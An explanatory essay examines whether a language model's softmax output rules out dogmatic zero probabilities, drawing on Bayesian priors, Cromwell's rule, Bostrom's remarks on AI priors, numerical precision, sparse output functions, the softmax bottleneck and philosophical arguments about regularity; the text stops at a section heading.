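# Whether softmax outputs rule out dogmatic zero probabilities in language models

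## The demand for open-minded priors and how a language model assigns probabilities

Bayesian reasoning is a method for revising beliefs using probabilities. Before seeing the evidence, the reasoner assigns a probability to each hypothesis about how the data arise. These starting probabilities are called the prior. The reasoner then uses a fixed rule to raise or lower them in light of the evidence. A well-known hazard is that a hypothesis that starts at exactly zero stays at zero, however much evidence supports it. If the hypothesis could have been true, this starting value is called a dogmatic zero.

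Large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, also assign probabilities, but to pieces of text. Their last step is usually a function called the softmax, which never outputs a zero. Whether this rules out dogmatic zeros in language models depends on what the probabilities are probabilities of.

### Why zero differs from very small

Bayes' rule is easiest to use in terms of odds. The odds on a hypothesis $H$ are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. After some evidence $E$ comes in,

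$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\text{not } H \mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \text{not } H)}.$$

The left side is the posterior odds, the first factor on the right is the prior odds, and the second is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the evidence is if $H$ is true than if it is false. (To derive this, write the ordinary form of Bayes' rule once for $H$ and once for its negation, then divide. The overall probability of the evidence cancels.)

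Suppose a coin is either fair or has heads on both sides, and it lands heads 20 times in a row. A two-headed coin always does this and a fair coin does it with probability $1/2^{20}$, so the likelihood ratio is $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576. An observer who began with odds of 1 to 1,000 on the two-headed coin now has odds of about 1,049 to 1 in favour. An observer who began at 1 to 1,000,000 now has close to even odds. An observer who began at 0 to 1 stays there however many more heads follow, because zero times any finite likelihood ratio is zero.

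Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. Each head adds one unit to the base-2 log odds, so a prior of one in a million needs about 20 heads to reach even odds, and a prior of $10^{-30}$ needs about 100. A prior of zero has log odds of minus infinity, and, as Arbital's *Empirical probabilities are not exactly 0 or 1* explains, no finite amount of finite-strength evidence can raise that to a finite value. Even $10^{-30}$ is therefore different in principle from zero, but whether the difference matters in practice depends on the number of tosses. After only 20 tosses, an observer who started at $10^{-30}$ is about as unpersuaded as one who started at zero. In that case $10^{-30}$ is an effective zero, meaning a positive probability too small to matter given the available evidence.

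The complaint is only about zeros that a reasoner assigns before seeing the evidence. Evidence can justify a probability of zero. If the coin lands tails once, the probability that it is two-headed drops to zero and should stay there, because a two-headed coin cannot land tails.

### Cromwell's rule

The statistician Dennis Lindley gave the name Cromwell's rule to the advice not to assign zero probability to anything that might be true. The name comes from Oliver Cromwell's 1650 letter to the Church of Scotland, which begged its leaders to think it possible that they might be mistaken. In *Making Decisions* (second edition, 1991), Lindley advises the reader to "leave a little probability for the moon being made of green cheese", and says one in a million is enough. A reader who assigned zero would have to remain unconvinced even if astronauts returned with samples of the cheese.

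Understanding Uncertainty's *Cromwell's Law*, from a Cambridge programme on the public understanding of risk, gives the usual version of the rule, which allows a probability of 1 only for what logic can show to be true and 0 only for what logic can show to be false. An example in Lindley (1980), *The Bayesian Approach to Statistics*, illustrates the distinction, though Lindley uses it for another purpose. A person asked to guess the breadth of a desk would find two or three feet reasonable and 500 feet wildly unlikely, while minus five feet is illogical. Cromwell's rule requires some probability, however small, for 500 feet but allows zero for minus five feet.

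The basic laws of probability don't require anyone to follow the rule. They allow every value from 0 to 1 inclusive, and a person whose prior is full of zeros can still be consistent. Lindley therefore suggested strengthening the Bayesian scheme to exclude zeros, arguing that zero probabilities are "in a sense, unreasonable". Philosophers call a closely related demand regularity, and some of them reject it.

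The exemption for logic is also not clear-cut, since people are often unsure whether a mathematical statement is true. The obvious extension of the rule would ban extreme probabilities for any sentence that nobody has yet proved or disproved. *Logical Induction* (2016), which describes a formal method for assigning probabilities to mathematical sentences ahead of any proof, reports that its method breaks this extended rule. In the limit, though, the method gives positive probability to all the sentences in a set being true together, provided that they are mutually consistent and a computer program can list them. So a zero need not be permanent if the reasoner revises its beliefs by some procedure other than Bayes' rule, which multiplies odds and so leaves a zero at zero.

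### Bostrom's unteachable AI

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives a well-known version of the worry about AI in *Superintelligence* (2014). Chapter 13 discusses the choices that builders of a very capable AI would face, including the choice of its epistemology, the principles by which it judges factual claims. In Bayesian terms, this means choosing a prior over possible worlds.

Bostrom is worried about an AI whose beliefs are sound enough to make it effective nearly everywhere but wrong on one matter of great importance. Such an AI could do more harm than one with a badly broken way of forming beliefs, which would not be very intelligent. One of his examples is an AI with a prior that "assigns zero probability to the universe being infinite". It would reject every cosmological theory with an infinite universe, whatever astronomers observed, and might make foolish choices as a result.

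A second example is a prior that gives zero probability to the universe not being Turing-computable, which means roughly that no computer program could reproduce its behaviour. Bostrom notes that many priors in the theoretical literature have this feature. Some of them weigh each possible world by the length of the shortest program that generates it, so a world that no program generates gets no weight, even though nobody decided it was impossible. The book also mentions priors that rule out mind–body dualism or irreducible moral facts before any evidence arrives.

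In an endnote to the previous chapter, Bostrom discusses the same difficulty as a problem with the list of possible worlds. He suggests that if nineteenth-century scientists had made such a list from the physics of their day, they would probably have left out non-Euclidean spacetime and the many-worlds version of quantum theory. People today may be overlooking equally large possibilities. A longer list helps, but nobody can be sure that it is complete, and ideally, for Bostrom, the AI would be able to extend the list itself.

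Bostrom is still not very worried about priors in general. Moderate differences between them should matter little once there is plenty of evidence, and a superintelligent reasoner should reach much the same conclusions from a wide range of priors. He therefore aims only to avoid a prior so extreme that the AI could not learn vital truths even with abundant experience and analysis. In an endnote, he suggests mixing many diverse priors. This would help avoid zero probabilities, because a weighted average of priors is positive wherever any prior in the mix is positive.

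The coin example supports both parts of this view. After 40 heads in a row, the observers who began at 1 to 1,000 and 1 to 1,000,000 are each more than 99.999 percent sure that the coin has two heads, so the thousandfold difference between their starting odds no longer matters. The observer who began at zero is still at zero. It is reasonable to hope that observers will converge, but only if they all gave the truth some chance at the start.

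Bostrom imagined designers who choose a prior, or at least a method that fixes one. A language model's developers instead choose an architecture and a body of text, and training sets the model's billions of parameters, so nobody writes in a prior directly. If the model has anything like a prior, one has to look for it in the probabilities the model outputs.

### From logits to the probability of a text

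A language model's vocabulary is a fixed list of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, puts the usual size between ten thousand and a few hundred thousand tokens. The network condenses the text so far into a single list of numbers, typically thousands long. Each token has its own list of the same length. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results gives that token's logit, a raw score for how well it would fit next.

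A logit can be any real number, negative ones included, so logits are not yet probabilities. The softmax converts them. It raises the constant $e$ (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides by the sum:

$$P(\text{token } v \mid \text{text so far}) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}},$$

where $z_v$ is the logit of token $v$ and the sum runs over every token $u$ in the vocabulary. The exponential makes each entry positive and the division makes the entries add up to one. Only differences between logits matter. Adding ten to all of them multiplies the top and the bottom of the fraction by the same amount and leaves the probabilities where they were.

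The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the tokens before it. The vocabulary includes an end-of-text marker so that the model can stop, and this marker is the last token of every finished text.

Suppose a toy model has three vocabulary entries, "rock", "cheese" and the end marker, and its prompt is "The moon is made of". The table gives invented logits for three successive steps, each followed by its softmax probability.

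| Text so far | rock | cheese | end of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| The moon is made of | 4 → 0.950 | 1 → 0.047 | −2 → 0.002 |
| The moon is made of cheese | −1 → 0.017 | 0 → 0.047 | 3 → 0.936 |
| The moon is made of cheese rock | −2 → 0.007 | −1 → 0.018 | 3 → 0.976 |

In the first row, the exponentials are 54.60, 2.72 and 0.14, which add up to about 57.45. The probability of "cheese" is therefore 2.72 divided by 57.45, or 0.047. The probability that the model continues the prompt with "cheese rock" and then stops is 0.047 × 0.017 × 0.976, or about 0.0008, even though this continuation hardly makes sense. If training lowered the first logit for "cheese" from 1 to −40, the word would still have a probability of about $8 \times 10^{-20}$.

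The product of token probabilities shrinks quickly even for ordinary text. A passage of 100 tokens, each with a probability of one in ten, has a probability of $10^{-100}$. A tiny probability for one exact text therefore doesn't mean that the model assigns a low probability to its content, because there are very many ways to write a passage.

Training adjusts the network to make the texts in its training data as probable as possible. Aboulalaâ asks why one would not simply use the observed frequencies of those texts. The main reason is that any text missing from the data would get a probability of zero, so the model could never write anything new. Older language models built on word counts had the same problem on a smaller scale, and their developers fixed it by smoothing, which moves a little probability to sequences missing from the counts. *On Architectures for Including Visual Information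 in Neural Language Models* (2019) points out that a softmax makes smoothing unnecessary, because the exponential is never zero and so no word gets a probability of zero.

The product rule also connects language models to Bayes' rule. The probability of a continuation given a prompt equals the probability of the prompt and continuation together divided by the probability of the prompt. Giving a model a prompt is therefore formally the same operation as giving a Bayesian reasoner evidence, with a string of tokens as the evidence. The division is undefined only if the prompt has a probability of zero, and a softmax gives every prompt a probability above zero.

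### Tokens, texts and hypotheses

The argument that language models are open-minded by construction goes as follows. A softmax gives every token a positive probability in every context. A text is a finite sequence of tokens, so its probability is a product of finitely many positive numbers, which is also positive. Since a dogmatic zero is a probability of exactly zero, a language model has none and therefore obeys Cromwell's rule.

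Researchers treat the part about texts as routine, and sometimes as a nuisance. A tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, has one standard way of cutting any given word, but other cuts of the same letters exist, and a model should never need them. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) points out that a softmax model spends some probability on every one of these useless strings all the same. Its first remedy is to condition on the standard cuts, which amounts to putting zeros in on purpose. (Many systems also set unlikely tokens to zero at the moment of choosing one, a practice known as truncated sampling.)

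The last step of the argument is problematic because it moves from strings of tokens to beliefs about the world. A probability of zero could apply to the next token, a whole text, or a hypothesis, but the softmax formula and the product rule cover only tokens and texts. Aboulalaâ remarks that "no term in its objective refers to the world", where the objective is the quantity that training optimises, and that a high probability marks a text as typical, not necessarily correct.

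*Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) shows that the probability a model assigns to a token can differ greatly from the probability of the event the token describes. Suppose a coin lands heads 60 percent of the time. A model that completes a sentence about a toss will reflect how often people write "heads", and people may favour the word for reasons unrelated to coins. A model that is rewarded for predicting the toss correctly should output "heads" every time, which pushes the token's probability towards 1. The probability of the coin landing heads is 0.6 in both cases. In the paper's other main example, a tenth of the population thinks that the Earth is flat. A model that mirrors what people say will assert this about one time in ten, but a model with access to the scientific evidence should assign the claim a much lower probability.

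Adding up the probabilities of all the texts that express a claim helps in simple cases, since "heads" and "the coin landed on heads" clearly belong together. But Wagner and Abend ask where "probably heads" should go, and there is no obvious answer. They would rather have the model state a probability in words, though they concede that the figures models state are often inaccurate. Stated probabilities can also be dogmatic zeros. The softmax does not prevent a model from writing that the chance of something is 0 percent, because "0" is a token like any other.

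The two-headed coin example shows that an observer can give every text a positive probability and still give a hypothesis zero probability. If we write H for heads and T for tails, a run of tosses is a text in a two-letter alphabet. The observer who is certain that the coin is fair gives every finite run a positive probability, including one in 1,048,576 for 20 heads in a row. But this observer gives the two-headed hypothesis a probability of zero, and so after 20 heads still gives heads a probability of one half on the next toss. The observer who began with odds of 1 to 1,000 that the coin was two-headed now gives heads more than 99.9 percent.

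## What the softmax formula proves about zero probabilities

The claim about tokens and texts is correct and has a short proof. The proof also gives a lower bound on every token's probability, which helps in judging how much the guarantee matters.

### A floor under every token

Let $V$ be the number of tokens in the vocabulary and $R$ the gap between the highest and lowest logits in some context. The numerator of the softmax fraction is at least $e^{z_{\min}}$, where $z_{\min}$ is the lowest logit. The denominator has $V$ terms, none larger than $e^{z_{\max}}$. So for every token $v$,

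$$P(v \mid \text{text so far}) \;\ge\; \frac{e^{z_{\min}}}{V e^{z_{\max}}} = \frac{e^{-R}}{V}.$$

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a gap of 40, every token has a probability of at least about $4 \times 10^{-23}$. If the gap never exceeds 40, a text of $n$ tokens has a probability of at least that floor raised to the $n$th power, which is about $10^{-2237}$ for 100 tokens.

*The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) states the same guarantee, provided that the logits are finite, the softmax covers the whole vocabulary, and the text is finite and permitted by the generation rules. It adds that many correct answers have such low probability that finite sampling will in effect never find them.

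The floor depends heavily on $R$. Just before computing the logits, virtually all widely used models rescale the network's final list of numbers to a standard length. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) explains that this puts the list on the surface of a sphere, which the output layer then stretches into a high-dimensional ellipse. An ellipse has a finite size, so a model's weights fix the largest gap that any prompt could produce. Without this limit, every token would still have a positive probability in every context, but no single floor would hold for all contexts.

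Some developers also limit the logits directly. Google's report *Gemma 2* (2024) describes passing each final logit $z$ through the function $30 \tanh(z/30)$, which keeps it between −30 and 30. The gap between any two logits is then at most 60, so with a vocabulary of 250,000 tokens, no token's probability can fall below about $3.5 \times 10^{-32}$.

### What training adds

The usual training objective, cross-entropy, gives each token in the data a loss of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave that token. The loss is 0.69 for a probability of one half and 13.8 for one in a million. For a probability of zero it would be infinite, and one such token would make the average loss over the whole training set infinite. Perplexity, the standard test score for language models, is the exponential of the average loss, and Martins, Marinho and Martins (2020) point out in *Sparse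 Text Generation* that a zero on one word of a test text makes the score for the entire text infinite. Smoothing solved this problem in the older word-count models. With a softmax, the loss on a single token can't exceed $R + \ln V$, about 51.5 in the example above.

During training, the slope of the loss with respect to a token's logit is $p - 1$ if the token came next and $p$ if it didn't, where $p$ is the probability the model gave it. When a token turns up after the model had almost ruled it out, training therefore pushes its logit up with nearly full strength. When a token doesn't turn up, training pushes its logit down in proportion to $p$, so the push weakens as the probability falls but never reaches zero.

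Cross-entropy therefore penalizes a zero only when the token follows that context in the training data. If a token never follows a given context in the data, giving it a probability of exactly zero would minimize the loss for that context. The softmax still keeps the probability positive, and what the model has learned from similar contexts may keep it well above the floor.

How low such probabilities go can depend on settings that have little to do with the data. In *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (2026), Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen trained a small Transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to add numbers modulo 31. They tracked the margin, which is how far the correct answer's logit is above those of all the wrong answers combined. They used weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights, and an optimiser that includes a small constant to avoid division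 by zero. With the constant at its usual $10^{-8}$, the margin settled at about 18.4, which gives the wrong answers a total probability of about $10^{-8}$. Changing the constant moved the plateau to where their formula predicted. When they turned weight decay off, the margin kept climbing. The wrong answers' probability therefore came from an optimiser setting and carried no information about how plausible they were. This was a toy task with one right answer, so it provides little evidence about very low probabilities in a large model trained on ordinary text.

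### Masks and rounding

Developers sometimes want exact zeros, such as when a model's output must be valid code or a choice from a fixed menu. They can set the logits of disallowed tokens to minus infinity, which makes their exponentials zero. The proof above does not apply to these tokens because their logits aren't finite. Unlike truncated sampling, this kind of mask doesn't depend on how probable a token is.

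Rounding can turn a small positive probability into an exact zero, because computers store most numbers in formats with a limited range. The smallest positive number in the common 32-bit format is about $1.4 \times 10^{-45}$, so a token's stored probability is zero if its logit is more than roughly 104 nats (units of the natural logarithm) below the highest one. Barron and colleagues, who count only numbers down to about $10^{-38}$, put the limit near 88. In 16-bit half precision, the limit is only about 17. The toy model's probability for "cheese", with its logit lowered to −40 against 4 for "rock", would stay positive in 32 bits but round to zero in half precision.

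Storing the logarithm of the probability avoids this problem, since all of these formats can easily represent a log-probability of −44. Logarithms matter even more for whole texts. A probability of $10^{-100}$ is ordinary for a passage of 100 tokens, and 32-bit arithmetic rounds it to zero but can represent its logarithm, which is about −230.

Softmax probabilities round up to 1 at a much smaller margin than they round down to 0, and Cromwell's rule forbids both. Barron and colleagues give the example of three logits, 9, −9 and −9. After the usual rescaling, the softmax denominator is 1 plus about $3 \times 10^{-8}$. Since 32-bit numbers just above 1 are about $1.2 \times 10^{-7}$ apart, the sum rounds to exactly 1. Standard software then gives the top token probability 1 and the other two small positive probabilities. In 32 bits, this rounding happens once the margin passes 16.6. In bfloat16,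 a 16-bit format with a wide range but few digits, it happens at 5.5, when the other tokens together still have about 0.4 percent of the probability.

This rounding affects training. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) coined the term "softmax collapse" for the point at which the computed loss becomes exactly zero and the correct answer's logit stops receiving any gradient. In *Delayed Robustness Is Not Grokking* (2026), van den Beemt, van Laarhoven and Loog distinguish this from ordinary underflow, where the small exponentials themselves become zero. They consider higher precision a temporary fix for both, because cross-entropy keeps enlarging the logits. In their image classifier, which lacked the normalisation that modern networks use, the logits became too large even for 64-bit numbers within a million updates. Barron and colleagues avoid the rounding to 1 by leaving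 the largest term out of the sum and combining it with the rest in logarithmic form.

A zero from underflow is still not dogmatic in the Bayesian sense, at least during training. If a token appears in the data after its stored probability has underflowed to zero, the loss is large but finite, because standard code computes it from the logits. The gradient of the loss with respect to the token's logit is $0 - 1 = -1$, its largest possible magnitude. Bayes' rule would keep the probability at zero, but gradient descent raises the logit and can make the probability positive again.

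### Output functions that give exact zeros

Researchers have also built replacements for the softmax that can output zeros. Sparsemax subtracts a common threshold from all the logits and sets any negative results to zero, choosing the threshold so that the remaining numbers add up to 1. For logits of 1, 0.6 and −0.5, the threshold is 0.3 and the probabilities are 0.7, 0.3 and 0. A softmax would give the third token about 12 percent, so sparsemax can assign zero to plausible continuations as well as absurd ones.

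Sparsemax belongs to a family of functions called entmax, with a parameter $\alpha$. Setting $\alpha = 1$ gives the softmax, $\alpha = 2$ gives sparsemax, and as $\alpha$ grows without limit all the probability goes to the top token. Any $\alpha$ above 1 can produce exact zeros. The usual practice was to train language models with a softmax and remove the least likely words when generating text. Martins and colleagues trained with entmax instead, so that the model itself would learn which words to exclude. In their tests, human judges rated the stories generated with entmax as more engaging and coherent.

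Cross-entropy won't work for such a model because it becomes infinite when a word with probability zero appears in the data, which will happen sooner or later. Entmax has its own loss, which stays finite. If the third token in the example is correct, the loss is 1.59 and its slope with respect to that token's logit is −1, so training can raise the token's probability above zero again. For evaluation, Martins and colleagues propose a version of perplexity that adds a small amount to every probability and rescales, which is the old smoothing applied by hand.

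Once training ends, though, an entmax zero is as fixed as any other zero for that context. Any text that contains the excluded token at that point has probability zero, so the model's probabilities for what follows it are undefined. The guarantee of nonzero probabilities therefore depends on the output function and does not hold for all neural language models.

### Texts that never end

The guarantee covers finite texts, and a product of infinitely many positive numbers can be zero. This matters for laws that hold without exception. Consider the law "this token repeats forever", and suppose that at every step the other tokens hold at least some fixed probability $\varepsilon$ between them. The probability of $n$ repeats is then at most

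$$(1-\varepsilon)^n,$$

which tends to zero as $n$ grows. With $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$, a million repeats have a probability of at most 0.37, and ten million have at most 0.000045. The law itself requires infinitely many repeats, so it has a probability of exactly zero. It also keeps that zero after any number of repeats, since the same argument applies to the steps that remain.

So the same floor that gives every finite text a positive probability gives some statements about infinite texts a dogmatic zero. Any law that forbids a token at infinitely many positions also gets probability zero, including "the word 'cheese' never appears". A law that allows exceptions, such as "at least 99 percent of tokens are this one in the long run", can have a positive probability.

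A model with fixed weights and a bounded context always has such an $\varepsilon$. Only finitely many texts fit in the context, each gives every token a positive probability, and a finite set of positive numbers has a smallest member. Transformers don't need a bounded context for this. In *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models*, Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2022) prove that the internal values of a Transformer with a fixed number of layers stay within fixed limits however long the text becomes, so its softmax probabilities have a positive lower bound. The textbook *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) applies this argument to the end-of-text marker. Because the marker's probability never falls below some positive constant, the model eventually stops with probability 1, and all the infinite texts together have probability zero.

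Without a floor on the probability of stopping, a model can give positive probability to a text that never ends. Du and colleagues describe a recurrent network, which carries a state from one token to the next, with a vocabulary of just "a" and the end marker. Its state grows by one at each step, and the probability of stopping falls from $1/2$ to $1/(e+1)$, then $1/(e^2+1)$, and so on. That probability is always positive, yet the finite texts have a total probability of only 0.702. The remaining 0.298 goes to the text in which "a" repeats forever.

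Whether endless repetition has probability zero depends on how fast the chance of an exception shrinks. If that chance is $p_n$ at step $n$, and always below 1, the probability of never seeing an exception is the infinite product of the factors $1-p_n$, which is zero exactly when the sum of the $p_n$ is infinite. In a second network from the same paper, the chance of stopping falls only as $1/2, 1/3, 1/4$ and so on. The probability of continuing for $n$ steps is $1/(n+1)$, so endless repetition has probability zero even though the chance of stopping tends to zero. Bounded internal states rule out both this slow decay and the faster kind, and *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding* (2020) notes that common normalisation methods also keep the states of recurrent networks bounded.

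The observer who began at odds of 1 to 1,000 on a two-headed coin never gives heads a probability of exactly 1 on the next toss, but still gives "heads forever" a probability of about one in a thousand. This is possible because the probability of tails soon halves with every further head, so the sum of these probabilities is finite. A bounded softmax model can't do the same. If it has 100,000 tokens and its logits are at most 40 apart, the tokens other than "heads" always have a combined probability of at least about $4 \times 10^{-13}$. The model could match the observer's probability for heads after each of the first 50 heads, but not after the 51st, when the observer's probability of tails has dropped to about $2 \times 10^{-13}$.

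This departs from Bayesian reasoning, but only very slightly. With those figures, the pattern could repeat well over a trillion times before the floor lowered the probability of the whole run below one half. So if a model fails to pick up an exact pattern in a prompt of ordinary length, the cause must be something other than the floor.

### More tokens than dimensions

The formula also does not determine which positive probabilities a model can produce. Each token's logit depends on the network's final list of $D$ numbers and the token's own list of the same length. The network therefore has only $D$ numbers to set the logits of all $V$ tokens, and $D$ is usually far smaller than $V$. This mismatch is called the softmax bottleneck.

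*Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017) gives the original statement of the softmax bottleneck. The true log-probabilities form a table with a row for every context and a column for every token. The rank of the table is the number of independent patterns needed to build its rows. If $D$ is smaller than the rank minus one, the model must give a wrong distribution for at least one context, however it is trained. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) still treats the bottleneck as a limit on what a standard output layer can express.

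The smallest example has $D = 1$ and three tokens whose lists are the single numbers −1, 0 and 1. If the network outputs the number $h$, the logits are $-h$, 0 and $h$. The middle token has probability

$$\frac{1}{e^{-h} + 1 + e^{h}},$$

which is never zero but never exceeds one third either. When $h$ is positive the third token beats it, and when $h$ is negative the first does. Even if the middle token were certain to come next, the model could not give it more than a third. That is a milder relative of the dogmatic zero: evidence can move the probability, but only up to a ceiling that the weights have fixed in advance.

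Demeter, Kimmel and Downey (2020) show in *Stolen Probability* that the same thing can happen with more dimensions. Each token's list can be treated as a point in space, with a skin stretched tightly around all the points. If the output layer adds no separate constant to each logit, a token strictly inside the skin always ranks below at least one token on it. They found words inside the skin in small language models.

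Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, tested 150 public models, 7 of them language models and 143 translation models, for tokens that can never rank first. For each token, they looked for a list of numbers that would rank it first. A quick search settled most tokens, and an exact method decided the rest. Only 13 models had tokens that could never rank first. All 13 were translation models, and the tokens were mostly rare and garbled pieces of text. Seven language models is a small sample, and their lists had at most about a thousand numbers, but longer lists make it easier for a token to rank first.

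Later theory is also reassuring about the most likely tokens. In *Lost in Backpropagation*, Godey and Artzi (2026) prove that two dimensions are enough to bring the most likely token's probability as close as one wants to its correct value, for a vocabulary of any size. The tokens' lists must be suitably arranged, which was impossible in the example on a line. In *The Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens*, Basri and Jacobs (2026) extend the result to the top $m$ tokens. They show that even an output layer with random weights can produce accurate probabilities for rather large values of $m$, and their experiments on trained layers support this. They also derive an upper limit on how many probabilities any output layer can specify.

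Being able to represent a distribution doesn't mean that training will find it. Godey and Artzi invented SpamLang, a language in which every text is one symbol repeated. A Transformer can represent it almost perfectly. They trained one with lists of 576 numbers on vocabularies from 1,024 to 131,072 symbols, and even in the largest vocabulary each symbol occurred roughly 300 times. As the vocabulary grew, the model learned the pattern less well, until no learning rate they tried worked properly. Its samples would repeat the right symbol a few times and then switch to others. SpamLang's rule is the repetition law again, and here the model fails within twenty tokens, long before any floor could matter.

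They trace the failure to the training signal, which has to pass back through the same narrow layer to get from the logits to the rest of the network. In five families of language models, including Llama 3 and Qwen 3, that layer cut the signal's size by 95 to 99 percent. Part of what got through was noise spread over the tail.

The bottleneck limits how precisely a model can set the small positive probabilities that the softmax guarantees. Basri and Jacobs's result covers the top $m$ tokens, but a model that uses its few thousand numbers to get those right has little freedom left to adjust tens of thousands of unlikely tokens one by one. Their probabilities must move together, according to where their lists lie in relation to the others. At least one sampling rule uses this fact to decide which tokens to discard. An unlikely token's probability of $10^{-12}$ may come from the text the model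 learned from or merely from the position of the token's neighbours, and the softmax would make it positive in either case.

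## Philosophical arguments over whether a prior may contain zeros

Supporters of regularity, the demand that every possibility get a positive probability, include the philosophers Abner Shimony, David Lewis and Brian Skyrms. Alan Hájek, in *Staying Regular?*, lists ten reasons to care about it and then rejects it. Some arguments for regularity concern the hypotheses a reasoner might come to believe, but a softmax helps only with those that concern the evidence a reasoner might receive.

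### Arguments from learning and betting

When a Bayesian reasoner learns $E$, the new probability of a hypothesis $H$ is

$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(H \text{ and } E)}{P(E)}.$$

When a reasoner learns $E$, conditionalization changes the probability of a hypothesis $H$ to $P(H \wedge E)/P(E)$. If the reasoner gave $E$ a probability of zero, this fraction is 0/0 and the new probability is undefined. Lewis argued in 1980 that it should make sense to learn anything possible, so every possible piece of evidence needs a positive probability. He also made the familiar objection that someone who starts by giving a hypothesis zero probability will reject it whatever the evidence.

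A softmax model fully meets Lewis's demand about evidence because it gives every prompt a positive probability. This does not prevent stubbornness, which is a fault in how a reasoner treats hypotheses.

Kenny Easwaran (2014), in *Regularity and Hyperreal Credences*, rejects both of Lewis's arguments because they rely on defining conditional probability as a ratio. Karl Popper and others treated it as basic, so that $P(H \mid E)$ can have a value even when $P(E)$ is zero. Hájek's example is a dart thrown at random at the line from 0 to 1. Given that the dart lands on exactly ½, the probability that it lands there is obviously 1, although the ratio is 0/0. Under Popper's approach, a hypothesis's probability can rise from zero, but only on evidence that also had probability zero. Easwaran argues that if nobody could ever observe such evidence, it isn't stubborn to remain unconvinced.

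This is a good defence of assigning zero probability to infinitely precise landing points, but it doesn't justify every zero. Anyone can watch a coin land heads 20 times, but an observer who gave zero prior probability to the coin being two-headed will still give it zero afterwards.

The betting argument dates from 1955, when Shimony and John Kemeny each published a version. Someone who gives $A$ a probability of $p$ should consider $p$ dollars a fair price at which to buy or sell a ticket that pays one dollar if $A$ is true. If $p$ is zero, giving the ticket away counts as fair, but the giver can't gain anything and will lose a dollar if $A$ is true. By Shimony's definition, quoted in *On Falling Short of Strict Coherence* (1968), betting rates are strictly incoherent if they allow a set of bets on which the bettor "can at best lose nothing" and might lose something. Kemeny showed in *Fair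 bets and inductive probabilities* (1955) that the ordinary probability axioms are exactly what a person needs to avoid a guaranteed loss. Avoiding Shimony's bets takes one more axiom, regularity, which Kemeny called "highly controversial".

Easwaran replies that a probability determines which bets are favourable at prices above or below the fair one, but need not determine what to do at exactly that price. The ordinary argument still works under this view, because if a set of bets guarantees a loss of one dollar, shifting each price by a fraction of a cent makes every bet look favourable and still guarantees a loss. The argument for regularity fails because it depends on a price of exactly zero. A person can refuse to give the ticket away because doing so might cost something and can't bring anything in.

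Even if the betting argument succeeded, it would rule out zeros but not effective zeros.

### Whether 0 and 1 are probabilities at all

In *0 And 1 Are Not Probabilities*, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposes to leave 0 and 1 out of the probabilities, as mathematicians leave infinity out of the real numbers. He measures log odds in decibels, which are ten times the base-10 logarithm of the odds, so the distance between two probabilities is the amount of evidence needed to get from one to the other. Going from 0.9999 to 0.99999 takes 10 decibels, far more than going from 0.502 to 0.503. On this scale, 0 and 1 are infinitely far from every other probability, so no finite amount of evidence is enough to reach them.

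The usual reply is that probability theory needs both values. Let $\bot$ be a contradiction, such as "it is raining and it is not raining". Any claim $A$ is incompatible with $\bot$, so the addition rule gives

$$P(A \text{ or } \bot) = P(A) + P(\bot).$$

Additivity gives $P(A \text{ or } \bot) = P(A) + P(\bot)$, since $A$ and a contradiction $\bot$ cannot both be true. But "$A$ or $\bot$" is true in exactly the cases where $A$ is, so $P(\bot)$ must be 0, and the negation of a contradiction must have probability 1. Yudkowsky accepts that excluding 0 and 1 would require new derivations of theorems that add up all the possibilities to get 1. He considers a special symbol for "all possibilities I haven't considered", but would prefer a theory without one.

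The decibel scale is useful for showing how much evidence certainty would take, but leaving out the endpoints is a choice about the scale, so it doesn't prove that certainty is never appropriate. A softmax doesn't follow the proposal either, because its outputs add up to exactly 1 and so assign probability 1 to the next token coming from its vocabulary.

### Why a prior over a continuum must contain zeros

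The strongest objection to regularity is a counting argument. Among hypotheses that exclude one another, fewer than $n$ can have a probability above $1/n$, since otherwise the total would exceed 1. So at most one has a probability above 1/2, and at most two above 1/3. Every positive number is above $1/n$ for some $n$, so we can list all the hypotheses with positive probability by going through these groups in order. Mathematicians call a set countable if its members can be listed this way. The real numbers between 0 and 1 are not countable, so any prior over them gives zero to all but countably many.

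A coin's bias, its long-run share of heads, could be any number from 0 to 1. If an observer spreads probability evenly over this range, each interval gets a probability equal to its length and each exact value gets zero. After $n$ heads in a row, this observer gives heads a probability of $(n+1)/(n+2)$ on the next toss, which is about 0.95 after 20 heads and 0.999 after 1,000. After 1,000 heads, the observer is almost certain that the bias is above 0.99, although the hypothesis that it is exactly 1 still has a probability of zero. That zero does little harm to the observer's predictions because a bias just below 1 gives heads almost the same probability.

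The observer's probability of tails falls from 1/2 to 1/3 to 1/4 and so on, like the chance of stopping in the second network that Du and colleagues describe, so an endless run of heads again has probability zero. An observer who cares whether the coin is exactly two-headed must give that one value a positive probability, and by the counting argument an observer can do this for countably many values.

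Zeros are unavoidable over a continuum, but a reasoner can choose where to put them. In *A Classical Way Forward for the Regularity and Normalization Problems*, Pruss (2021) argues that the usual philosophical examples, such as infinite sequences of tosses, don't come up in scientific practice. For the problem cases that do, Pruss proposes choosing an ordinary probability measure that preserves "enough" regularity.

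### Infinitesimal probabilities

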